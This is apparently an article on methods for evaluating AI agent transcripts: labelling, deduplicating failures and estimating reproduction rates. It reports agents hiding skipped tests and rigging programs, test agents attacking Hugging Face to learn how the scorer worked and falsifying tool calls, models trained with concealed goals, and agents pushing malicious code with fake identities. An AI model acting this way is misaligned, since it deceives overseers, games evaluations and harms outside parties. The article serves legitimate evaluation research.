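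These studies compare different things, so their kappas aren't directly comparable. Still, agreement was highest where readers answered a yes-or-no question about a visible result, and lowest where they also had to choose which passages to label. For the skipped-test example, "Does the final message say that the agent skipped the test?" should produce more consistent answers than "Mark every place where the agent is evasive". The yes-or-no question may miss some evasion, so a team might use the broader instruction to explore the transcripts and the yes-or-no question to count findings.

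### Settling disagreements

Adjudication means settling disputed or unclear labels under a stated procedure. A sound procedure could run as follows:

1. Give every reader the same definition, task instructions, transcript and tool results. If one person sees the model's reasoning and another doesn't, they are judging different evidence.
2. Have at least two people label the runs independently, with a supporting quotation for each label and the option "can't tell".
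3. Calculate agreement from these first labels, before anyone discusses them.
4. List every disagreement and its cause. A reader may have missed a passage, or the two may have interpreted the definition differently.
5. Ask a third person to label the disputed runs without seeing the earlier labels.
6. Revise the definition if its wording caused the disagreement.
7. Relabel all the runs under the new definition, including those on which everyone agreed.

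*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends hiding the software's verdicts and the researcher's expected result from the people who read the transcripts. Researchers who label runs for their own study should also shuffle them, because someone who knows that the first 20 runs come from the old version of an agent and the next 20 from the repaired one may look less hard for the fault in the second set.

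Two readers may disagree about whether run B contains a second untrue statement. One says yes because the agent had no evidence that the test was flaky. The other says no because the test might be flaky. They agree about what the transcript contains but interpret "untrue" differently. The team could revise the question to "Does the agent skip the test and give a reason that nothing in the transcript supports?" Both readers could then answer yes without deciding what the agent believed.

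A third reader won't always produce a majority. In Song and colleagues' study, all three people chose different labels in 27 of 391 cases. A majority vote also treats a two-to-one decision like a unanimous one. Dubois and colleagues mention an alternative, the Delphi method, in which people typically revise their answers over several rounds after seeing an anonymous summary of the group's views.

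Some cases should stay disputed. If 12 of 40 runs clearly show a behaviour and three more are disputed, the team can report a rate between 30% and 37.5%. Forcing a verdict on the three would give a single figure that looks more certain than it is.

### Reading transcripts changes the criteria

Definitions often need revision because people learn what to look for as they read. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) calls this criteria drift. The researchers built a tool that helps people write criteria for grading a model's outputs, and found that people need criteria to grade but also work out their criteria by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, which makes it hard to write a complete list in advance.

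Suppose a reader labels runs for whether the agent "hid" a skipped test, and at first checks only the final message. In the fifteenth run, the agent mentions the skipped test halfway through but not in the final message. The reader decides that this counts as disclosure and checks every message from then on. The first 14 labels now follow a different rule from the rest, which is why the procedure above includes relabelling.

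Drift can make kappa too low or too high. Two readers who reach the unusual run at different points will disagree on some of the runs in between, even if they end up with the same view. If they read in the same order, they may adopt the same unwritten rule and get a high kappa that a third person, working only from the written definition, couldn't reproduce.

As with assertions, a team can limit the problem by writing the definition from one set of transcripts and testing it on another. In Song and colleagues' study, for example, three of the researchers each spent more than 20 hours reading 408 runs, and three language models reviewed the same runs. Together they proposed 716 descriptions of the agents' behaviour and merged them into the 23 aspects, which the researchers then tested on 408 runs of other tasks. New transcripts can still contain cases the definition does not cover, so it helps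 to record which version of the definition was used for each label.

### Using human labels to check a scanner

Reading every transcript is rarely practical, so people often label a sample and use it to check software that labels the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, calls this software a scanner, which can be anything from a word search to a model judge. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes seven stages: define the purpose, organise the transcripts, read some of them, refine the question, build the scanner, validate it and use the results. At the validation stage, one person may be enough for an objective question, such as whether code is valid, but a subjective one, such as whether an output is harmful, may need several.

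Dubois and colleagues, who include researchers from the Institute, illustrate the process with agents that scored unexpectedly badly on cybersecurity tasks. They read transcripts manually and found that some agents had refused to do the work. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They then wrote a model-based scanner with four categories, from no refusal to never attempting the task.

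Their validation guidance asks for a sample that covers every category, as well as successful, failed and borderline runs. If a scanner only flags suspicious runs, people should also read some that it didn't flag. Suppose it flags 50 of 1,000 runs, and people confirm 45 of them. They then read 95 of the other 950 runs and find two missed cases. Since they read one in ten, the scanner probably missed about 20 cases in total and found 45 of 65, or 69%. Someone who forgot to scale up the sample would calculate 45 of 47, or 96%. (Two missed cases are too few for a precise estimate, but 96% is clearly the wrong calculation.)

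Dubois and colleagues also advise researchers to include in the written rubric anything that affects what counts as a case, and to use the scanner's prompt only to explain how to apply the rubric. Otherwise, the scanner and the human readers could use different definitions. If researchers switch to another model, they need to validate the scanner again.

In the refusal example, one researcher labelled the validation set because the question seemed relatively objective. That is a little optimistic, because the category "partial refusal" requires the agent to eventually make "meaningful progress", and another reader might require more or less progress. One person's labels can test whether the scanner's results match that person's judgment, but a second reader is needed to test whether the category is clear.

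### Inferring motive in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI analysing about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had shared with one another.

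They concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many agents already believed that their tasks were impossible and had found a way to work out the expected answers. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got improperly. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so someone who knew only how it really worked could not have guessed this motive. The evidence for it comes from what the agents wrote.

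An agent's reasons for joining the attack could differ from the aim of the attack. According to the investigators, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would be useful and because they tended to help their "peers". Two readers could therefore answer "What was the motive?" differently without disagreeing about any transcript, if one meant the group's aim and the other meant an agent's reasons for joining.

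At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified, and the automatic search missed several cases that the investigators found themselves. The agents didn't seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, so it is better evidence than the tool records in this respect. It may still leave out some of what led an agent to act.

The investigators had too much text to read in full, so they delegated much of the analysis to what they called "often-unreliable AI agents". They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the experiments they were investigating. The results depended heavily on what counted as tampering. GPT-5.6 Sol found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but the investigators thought it had applied the criterion too narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, using looser criteria that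 included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer.

The investigators also corrected one of their own readings when they got more information. They first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages to mean a stage of a project, but on their third visit to OpenAI they learned that it was an agent's name. An automatic count that treated it as a project stage could have given the same result every time and still been wrong.

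Outsiders can only partly check the conclusion about motive. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators state that the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. A stronger check would be to restart agents from a point before they joined the attack, tell some of them that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, and see whether those agents join less often. But the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

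The investigation provides good evidence of the reasons the agents gave, but it didn't test whether changing those reasons would have changed their behaviour, or examine how training had produced that behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that investigating such questions fully could take weeks or months.

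## How are many failing runs reduced to distinct problems?

A thousand failing runs may come from only a handful of problems. To count them, someone has to decide whether each run shows a new problem or one already found. Software testers do the same with crashes, and they have been able to check their methods against known answers, which people who study agents can rarely do.

### The one-fix rule

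A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program large numbers of randomly altered inputs and saves the ones that make it crash. A single bug can produce thousands of these inputs. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) say that what counts as a distinct bug is subjective, but they offer a practical test, which later work calls the one-fix rule. Under this rule, two crashing inputs show the same bug if one minimal fix stops both crashes. The fix has to be minimal because a large change, such as deleting a whole feature, can stop unrelated crashes, which would then count as one bug.

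To apply the rule, the researchers needed a program with a long history of repairs, so they chose cxxfilt, which turns the encoded names in compiled C++ programs back into readable ones. Two fuzzers produced 57,142 crashing inputs for an old version. The researchers then built 812 versions from later changes to the code, ran every input on every version, and grouped the inputs by the change that stopped them from crashing.

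A memory error doesn't always crash a program, so an unrelated change can hide one. The researchers therefore added software that reports such errors even when the program keeps running. They also read every change that had stopped a crash, and split one large batch of changes into five separate fixes. Nine fixes accounted for nearly all the inputs. Another 98 inputs still caused errors in the newest version, and four others stopped causing errors for reasons the researchers couldn't explain.

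### How automatic grouping goes wrong

Testers looking for new bugs have no later fixes to compare, so they use quicker methods. AFL, one of the two fuzzers, records a coverage profile for each crash, which lists the steps the program took from one block of code to the next. A crash counts as new if its profile contains a step that no earlier crash contained, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes shared. Under this method, the nine bugs were counted as 57,044.

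Counting distinct coverage profiles overstates the number of bugs because a program can reach the same faulty line by many routes. The total somewhat exaggerates this overcount, since AFL removes duplicates only within one fuzzing session and the researchers pooled many sessions.

The other common method uses the call stack, a list of the functions in progress at the moment of the crash, with the most recent first. A stack hash is a fingerprint of the top few functions, usually three to five. With the top three, Klees and colleagues got 595 hashes for the nine bugs. That is a much better result, but still about 66 times too many. Their counts for five of the bugs show how uneven the errors were:

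| Bug | Crashing inputs | Stack hashes | Hashes also found in other crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 31,103 | 362 | 19 |
| D | 12,672 | 159 | 40 |
| E | 12,118 | 15 | 11 |
| H | 568 | 1 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Hashing identifies bug H perfectly but makes bug B look like 362 separate problems. The error with bug G is more serious. Only two inputs triggered it, and both shared hashes with other crashes, so a tester who kept one input per hash could have discarded both and missed the bug. Random sampling wouldn't have helped much, because only about one in 290 samples of 100 inputs would include an input that triggered G.

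The researchers report that about 16% of hashes were shared between bugs, but this figure seems to count a shared hash once for every bug it belongs to. If each hash is counted once, their table implies that at most about 10% were shared. Either way, stack hashes produced false merges as well as many false splits.

A small program in the paper shows how both errors arise. Two functions, `f` and `g`, each call `format`, which has a bug that damages a piece of text. `format` calls `prepare`, and `prepare` calls `output`, which crashes on the damaged text. A hash of the top three functions is the same whether `f` or `g` called `format`. A hash of the top five includes `f` or `g`, so it splits this one bug in two. Suppose another faulty function also damages text and passes it to `prepare`. A hash of the top two functions, `output` and `prepare`, would merge the two different bugs. Three is the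 right depth here, but a tester can know that only after finding the causes.

Fingerprints of agents' runs have the same weakness. In the skipped-test example, all four runs end with the agent reading a file, editing a file and running the tests. A fingerprint of the last three tool names would put them all in one group, including D, in which the agent rigged the program. A fingerprint of the last four would separate B because of its extra test run, but would still group A with C and D.

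Counting failures without grouping them properly can also distort comparisons. AFLFast, the second fuzzer, found far more "unique" crashes than AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). A team that compares two versions of an agent by their number of failing runs could make the same mistake. The exact error rates come from one program and may not apply to others, though Klees and colleagues cite a separate study in which both methods also overcounted.

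### Matching written reports

Written reports are less regular than crashes. Two models can describe one problem in different words and point to different lines of code, and a single report can cover several problems.

Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, merged reports from 24 combinations of model and agent software, each of which searched the same program for flaws twice. They split every report into single claims, each linked to its original report. Software then used the file, line, title and description to find possible matches in the existing list of problems, and a separate pass assigned the claim to one of them or proposed a new entry. Finally, the researchers audited the whole list for missed merges and splits. The 48 searches found 776 distinct confirmed problems.

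Splitting reports into individual problems before comparing them avoids a common source of false merges. Suppose one report describes an agent that switched off a test and falsely claimed a fix, and another describes an agent that rigged a program and falsely claimed a fix. If the reports are compared whole, they look like partial duplicates. After splitting, the false claims match and the other two problems stay separate.

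In the final audit, Galea Curmi and Wilde went back to reports that the models had rejected on a second look, and 84 groups survived review as candidates for the list. They then applied the one-fix rule to the full list, merging repeats into 55 existing entries and adding only 27 new ones.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses a model judge to apply the one-fix rule. Its benchmark compares the bugs that coding agents report with 2,457 bugs that programmers later fixed. Judging every pair would cost too much, so software first computes six measures of similarity, such as overlapping lines and shared function names, and keeps a pair if any of them is high enough. The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reads both descriptions with their code and decides whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other.

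The researchers tested this on 17,177 pairs, including 67 expert-confirmed matches. The filter discarded 97.3% of the pairs without losing a match. Over five runs, the judge averaged 98.8% precision and 97.6% recall. The precision is impressive because only 0.4% of the pairs were true matches, and precision normally falls when matches are rare. All the errors involved three pairs for which it was debatable whether one fix would be enough. The results may be slightly too favourable because the researchers had partly tuned one of the filter's thresholds on the same software projects.

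Like similarity scores, these matches aren't transitive, because the judge accepts a pair if fixing either problem would resolve the other. Suppose report X describes an agent that can edit test files, Z describes one that can edit system settings, and Y describes one that can edit any file. Fixing Y would resolve both X and Z, so Y matches each of them. But fixing X wouldn't resolve Z, and fixing Z wouldn't resolve X, so X and Z don't match.

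For this reason, Paina and colleagues measured accuracy on pairs. But when they merged the results of ten repeated runs, they joined all findings linked by a chain of matches. This reduced 27,737 findings to 7,472 and cost about $1,000. The error rates for pairs don't apply to that total, because a single wrong match can join two large groups.

### When the description fits but the problem is gone

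A report can describe a known problem accurately and still be wrong about the case under review. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave agents 265 code changes that contained known flaws and a repaired version of each. Agents often wrote almost the same report for both versions, naming the same function, operation and type of flaw, so comparing text, location or category can't separate the correct report from the mistaken one.

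Their judge, Claude Opus 5.5, works in three steps:

1. It writes down three to six conditions that distinguish the known flaw from similar ones nearby.
2. It checks whether any of the agent's findings meets those conditions.
3. It checks whether the cause is still present in the code under review.

Matching by location alone would have counted many missed flaws as found. In 68% of the cases where an agent missed the flaw, it had reported something in a file that contained the flaw but had given a different explanation.

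A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the first, Opus, on 96.9% of 2,143 reports. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and sided with Opus on 21. They also checked 25 of the agreements and found no errors, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as 11%. Both judges come from the same developer, so they may share some mistakes.

For agent transcripts, the equivalent of the third step is rereading the recorded run. A reviewer who has just read ten reports of agents hiding skipped tests could easily describe run C in the same words as run A. The reviewer would correct the mistake on reading C's closing message, in which the agent admits skipping the test.

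### Requiring three identical crashes

In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026), models have to produce inputs that crash a program. The benchmark identifies each crash by a signature, made up of the crash type and up to three function names from the call stack, so it doesn't need to judge descriptions. An input counts only if it crashes the program with the same signature in all three attempts.

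This rule removes accidental crashes, but it can also reject genuine faults. One input made a program call itself until it ran out of stack space. The program crashed every time, but at different points in the cycle of calls, so the rule rejected the input.

Repetition also can't show whether two different signatures have the same cause. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that one defect can count several times if models reach it by different routes. They accepted this because finding the root cause of every crash by hand would be impractical.

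Requiring three identical results would be even stricter for agents. A behaviour that appears in 80% of runs would appear in all three only about half the time, even if it always looked the same.

### Audits of models with implanted behaviours

Some fuzzing researchers plant bugs that print a special message when an input triggers them, which makes it easy to match a failure to its bug. AI researchers train models to have particular hidden behaviours, so that they know what an auditor should find. But these behaviours don't print a message, so someone has to decide whether the auditor's description fits the planted behaviour.

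In 2025, Anthropic tested an agent that investigates a model with a secret goal. The agent uncovered the goal in 13% of single attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and used another agentic loop to combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the rule for how closely a description must match the goal to count as a success. The researchers had used the same test while developing the agent, so its success rates on other models may be lower.

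Combining the findings requires the same decisions as merging duplicate reports. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, there would be a 75% chance that at least one found it. The hard part would then be recognising that answer among the wrong ones. A vote could select a wrong answer, because several agents may share a tempting but false hypothesis while only one is right. A false merge could also treat the right answer as the same as a more popular wrong one.

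The matching step is clearer in *AuditBench*, where Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it when asked. An investigating agent submits up to ten descriptions of possible behaviours, and a language model decides whether any of them matches the implanted one. Using only ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The best additional tools raised this above 50%.

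Allowing ten descriptions gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong one. If it accepted 2% of unrelated descriptions, an agent with ten wrong answers would pass 18% of the time. The score also ignores descriptions that don't match. An agent that submits the right answer with nine imaginary problems scores as well as one that submits only the right answer, although a team acting on the first agent's reports would waste much more time.

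It can also be unclear whether a description "captures" a behaviour. One group of models gives only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. "The model is too positive" describes the behaviour but omits the condition, while "the model treats Anthropic's staff differently" gives the condition without saying what the model does. A lenient grader might accept either description, and a strict one might reject both. Grading the behaviour and the condition separately would show which part the agent had found.

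Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes observed the implanted behaviour but failed the test because they took it for an incidental habit of the model. The success rate therefore depends on both whether an agent encounters the behaviour and how well it selects and describes its findings.

### Why the one-fix rule is hard to apply to a model

A programmer can repair one function and leave the rest of a program unchanged, but a developer who wants to stop a model from hiding skipped tests may have to train it further, which can change many behaviours at once. If the new model also no longer rigs programs, the two behaviours may have had the same cause, or the training may have removed two separate causes.

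Compiler testers have a milder version of this problem. In *On the Feasibility of Deduplicating Compiler Bugs with Bisection*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied compilers that mistranslate programs without crashing, which leaves no crash information to compare. For each failure, they use bisection to look for the compiler change that first caused it, testing a version halfway through the compiler's history and then repeatedly halving the remaining range.

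Failures that began with different changes probably have different causes. However, one change can introduce several bugs, so grouping by change alone can wrongly merge distinct bugs. To reduce these errors, Zhou and colleagues also compare which of the compiler's optimisations trigger each failure. Across five datasets, people needed an average of 34% and 11% less effort to find the same number of bugs with this method than with two earlier ones.

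A new release of a model is effectively one very large change. Testers could record which release first showed each behaviour, and behaviours that first appeared in different releases would be more likely to have different causes. Those that first appeared in the same release could still have many causes. Klees and colleagues split their batch of changes into five fixes, but there is no comparable way to divide a finished training run into one fix per behaviour.

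It is also harder to tell whether a fix has worked. The model may still show the behaviour, but less often or only on prompts that the developers didn't test.

### Testing smaller changes

Testers can change the model's prompt, tools or surroundings without changing the model itself. The table gives invented results for three such changes in the skipped-test example. In practice, testers would have to compare many runs with and without each change.

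| Change | Runs in which the behaviour changes | Runs in which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "You are finished only when all tests pass" from the prompt | A, B, C and D | None |
| Make the test files read-only | A, B and C | D |
| List skipped tests in the test report | A and B | C and D |

All three changes are small, but each groups the runs differently. The first removes a source of pressure, the second blocks an action, and the third makes a false claim harder to sustain. The team therefore has to decide which behaviour it wants to stop before it can group runs by their minimal fix.

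Removing a line from the prompt can show that several behaviours have the same trigger, but a trigger can have unrelated effects. Without the line about passing tests, an agent might also run fewer tests and ask the user more questions, and these changes should not be grouped with the skipped tests as one finding. Removing a line can also miss a trigger. If two lines in the prompt each push the agent to skip tests, removing either one may make no difference. Testers should also try removing an unrelated line of similar length to check whether any edit to the prompt changes the results.

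Changing a tool result through partial replay is more precise, but it works only in runs where the change makes sense. For example, the agent in D didn't skip any tests, so there are none to add to its test report, and this change can't show whether the false claims in A and D have the same cause.

The effect of blocking an action is harder to interpret than the effect of fixing a crash, because a crashing input stays the same after the repair, while an agent can try something else. If the agent can't edit the test file, it may rig the program instead, and what would have been run A becomes run D. That switch would be evidence that the two behaviours have a common cause that the new file permissions didn't remove, even though a count of skipped tests would make the problem look solved.

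### Grouping by the described mechanism

Paina et al. and Yang et al. used judges that compare explanations of a problem without testing a fix. This is reasonable for code because the reports point to particular lines, and a judge can trace the cause through them. Explanations of a model's behaviour are much harder to check because the same tool calls can fit several motives.

The models in AuditBench show that behaviours with the same description can have different causes. Each of the 14 behaviours appears in four models, some of which Sheshadri and colleagues trained on example conversations and others on invented documents. Removing the documents from the training data would leave the behaviour in the models that learned it from conversations.

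Grouping runs by what the agent visibly did is still the most practical starting point for most teams. Two reviewers can check whether an agent "switched off the failing test and didn't tell the user", but they would have to guess whether it "tried to please the user". Teams can then change prompts and tool results to look for a common cause in the groups that matter most. They should also read several runs from each large group, because the sorting software can group a rare problem with a common one, as it did with bug G.

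## How many runs does it take to say a behaviour was reproduced?

After sorting its failing runs into distinct problems, a team will want to know whether each problem recurs, both before and after an attempted fix. The usual measure is the reproduction rate, the share of fresh runs under stated conditions that show the behaviour. Estimating it often takes more runs than people expect.

### When the behaviour doesn't reappear

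If a behaviour appears in a share p of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, there is a 36% chance that it appears in none of 20 runs.

| True rate | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
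| 1% | 82% | 299 |

If the behaviour is missing from one new run, that shows only that the agent does not always do it. Huo and colleagues point out that a developer who sees a failure may not be able to tell whether a real defect, chance or a temporary condition in the environment caused it. A pass could also be due to chance or a temporary condition.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate when no run shows the behaviour. The 95% limit is the rate p at which n clean runs would occur only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n. Twenty clean runs give a limit of about 15% (13.9% by the exact formula), and a limit of 1% requires about 300 clean runs. The earlier limit of one in 174 for the AdvBench requests comes from this calculation with n = 520.

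The original report is uncertain too. In the skipped-test example, the agent hid the skipped test in two runs out of four. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 7% to 93%, so a colleague who sees no case in five runs has not contradicted the original report. Reported rates also tend to be too high when someone starts counting only after noticing a striking run, so the estimate should exclude the run that led to the discovery.

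These calculations are valid only if the runs are independent. Bhardwaj notes that some providers store and reuse responses to identical requests, so 20 "runs" could be one run copied 20 times. If the model is silently updated halfway through the test, the measured rate would combine the rates of two models.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose an old version of an agent skips the failing test in 3 of 20 runs and a new version does so in 9 of 20. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 12 cases in 40 runs as fixed and calculates how often chance would divide them at least this unevenly. The two-sided p-value is 0.08, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, although the rate tripled. With the same rates and twice as many runs (6 of 40 against 18 of 40), the p-value falls to 0.007.

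An approximate 95% interval for the difference is 2 to 53 percentage points. It excludes zero even though p is above 0.05, because Fisher's test is more conservative in small samples. The data suggest an increase, but its size is very uncertain, so a team that has to decide should collect more runs.

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs needed for each version:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

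Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Distinguishing 15% from 45% takes about 33 runs per version, while distinguishing 5% from 10% takes about 430. Fisher's test needs somewhat more runs.

Testing many behaviours at once produces false alarms. If a team compares 20 behaviours that haven't changed, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gives p < 0.05 can be as high as 64%. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. With 20 behaviours, the smallest p-value has to be 0.0025 or less for any change to count as significant.

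### What a claim of "the same rate" needs

A non-significant difference is not evidence that two rates are the same, because a small enough experiment will almost never find a significant difference, whatever the true rates are. If both versions skip the test in 3 of 20 runs, p is 1, but the 90% interval for the difference still runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points.

To claim that two rates are the same, a team has to choose a margin in advance, the largest difference it would consider unimportant. It can then claim sameness at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If both true rates are 15% and the margin is 10 percentage points, the team needs about 220 runs per version for an 80% chance of being able to make the claim. A 10-point margin may be reasonable for skipped tests that the agent admits to, but hardly for deleted databases.

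### Correcting a rate for labelling errors

A model judge or other scanner mislabels some runs, and this changes the measured rate. Its sensitivity (the same thing as recall) is the share of runs with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of runs without the behaviour that it leaves unflagged. If the true rate is p, the expected share of flagged runs is

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

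and solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 8% means a true rate of (0.08 − 0.05)/0.88, or about 3.4%. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag 32 of the 34 real cases and 48 of the other runs, so most of its flags would be wrong.

Such a judge also has a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 20 runs in which the behaviour never occurred. Someone should therefore read any flagged run before the team reports that the behaviour has returned.

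The correction fails when the observed rate is lower than the judge's false-alarm rate. An observed 4% would give a true rate of −1.1%, which means only that the behaviour is rare or that the error rates are wrong. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero. When their sum is close to 1, small errors in either figure produce large errors in the corrected rate.

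For rare behaviours, specificity matters most. Suppose the specificity of 0.95 comes from 100 hand-labelled runs without the behaviour, 95 of which the judge left unflagged. The 95% interval for specificity is about 0.89 to 0.98, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to 6.4%.

The judge's error rates must also apply to the runs under study. Suppose two versions of an agent both have a true rate of 3.4%, but the new version writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The judge would flag 8% of the old version's runs and 13% of the new one's, so the behaviour would falsely appear to have become more common. Measuring the judge's errors separately for each version corrects for this.

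Bhardwaj describes the measured success rate as the chance that the agent is right multiplied by the chance that the judge is right. This leaves out failures that the judge wrongly passes. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time and the judge is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures, the product is 18%, but the judge would pass 26% of runs.

### Success or misbehaviour over several runs

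People who use an agent repeatedly need to know more than its rate per run. The measure pass^k, which τ-bench popularised, is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. If each run succeeds with probability p, this is pᵏ, so an agent with a 90% success rate completes eight runs in a row only 43% of the time. From n recorded runs with c successes, the usual estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

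where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The result is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes.

Testers should calculate pass^k, the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, for each task and then average the results. Raising the average success rate to the power k instead can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the other half, while another succeeds half the time on every task. Both have an average success rate of 50%, but pass^4 is 50% for the first agent and about 6% for the second.

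For unwanted behaviour, the corresponding measure is the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of r per run, this chance is 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, so a behaviour with a rate of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 runs. If c of n recorded runs show the behaviour, the estimated chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). For example, if 2 of 20 runs show it, the estimated chance of seeing it at least once in five runs is 45%.

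If no recorded run shows the behaviour, this estimate is zero for every k, which is too reassuring. Twenty runs without the behaviour are compatible with a rate of almost 14%. At that rate, there is a 53% chance of seeing it at least once in five more runs.

### Can AgentAssay make testing cheaper?

Repeated runs quickly become expensive. Bhardwaj calculates that running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex agent run costs $5 to $15. AgentAssay, released in March 2026, is meant to reach equally reliable conclusions for less money.

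The tester chooses a required success rate, and the software calculates a 95% interval for the agent's actual rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", and a person decides whether to release the agent. Suppose the requirement is 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. The lower end of the interval is 79% after 50 runs and 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, and the agent passes.

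The rule for comparing two versions is less convincing. A new version fails if its success rate is significantly lower and the drop is at least the tester's limit, δ. It passes if the drop isn't significant and there were enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a drop of δ. With δ at 10 points and an old success rate of 90%, Bhardwaj's formula requires 215 runs per version. If the old version succeeded in 194 of them and the new one in 183, the new version would pass. It would not pass a test with a 10-point margin, because the one-sided 95% upper limit on the drop is 10.3 points. Under Bhardwaj's rule, a significant drop smaller than δ is also inconclusive, and more runs usually won't change that result.

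AgentAssay saves runs partly by testing sequentially. After every run, it updates a score that measures how much better the results fit a worsened agent than a sound one. With a required rate of 90% and a δ of 10 points, each success lowers the score by 0.12 and each failure raises it by 0.69. Testing stops with a verdict of "sound" if the score falls to −2.25, or "worsened" if it rises to 2.89. These limits are set in advance to control the error rates. A tester who instead checks an ordinary p-value after every run, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

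The other main technique is the behavioural fingerprint, which summarises a run in 14 numbers covering how often the agent used each tool, the number of steps, the length of the output, errors and recoveries, and cost. A standard test called Hotelling's T² compares the average fingerprints of two groups of runs, taking into account how the numbers vary together. The test can detect a change that doesn't affect the success rate, but it doesn't show whether the change matters. An agent that only became wordier could produce a significant difference, while the dishonest run A and the honest run C in the skipped-test example would have nearly identical fingerprints.

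Bhardwaj tested the framework with 7,605 runs of five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks, for a total of $227. He mainly claims that sequential testing saves 78% of runs, that fingerprints detect 86% of changes when pass/fail tests detect none, and that the full system saves 100% of the cost.

The experiments give these claims little support, because every run in the comparison passed and Bhardwaj had not introduced any faults. When every run succeeds, the sequential score falls by the same amount each time, so testing always stops at the same point. It stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which is where the 78% comes from. An agent that sometimes fails would need more runs. Bhardwaj estimates about 52 for one that succeeds 90% of the time.

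The 86% figure is even harder to interpret. Pass/fail tests detected nothing because the success rate never changed. The fingerprints had no known change to detect, so some or all of their detections could be false alarms. The paper also reports the figure as 0.86 in one place and 0.79 in another.

The full system saved 100% because it analysed only stored runs. That works for checking old transcripts against a new assertion, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that testing a new version for regressions requires running it. The test runs were also very short, averaging 106 to 561 tokens across models, so they are weak evidence about long agent tasks. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberately introduced regressions are in preparation. The three-way verdict is useful without them because it uses ordinary confidence intervals, but the claimed savings remain unproven.

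### What counts as one case?

Two teams can report very different rates from the same transcripts if they count different things. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off. The Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs across seven models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it.

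Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. The figures support several rates:

| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Actions per 100 runs | 16 |
| Runs with at least one action, all models | 10 of 122 (8%) |
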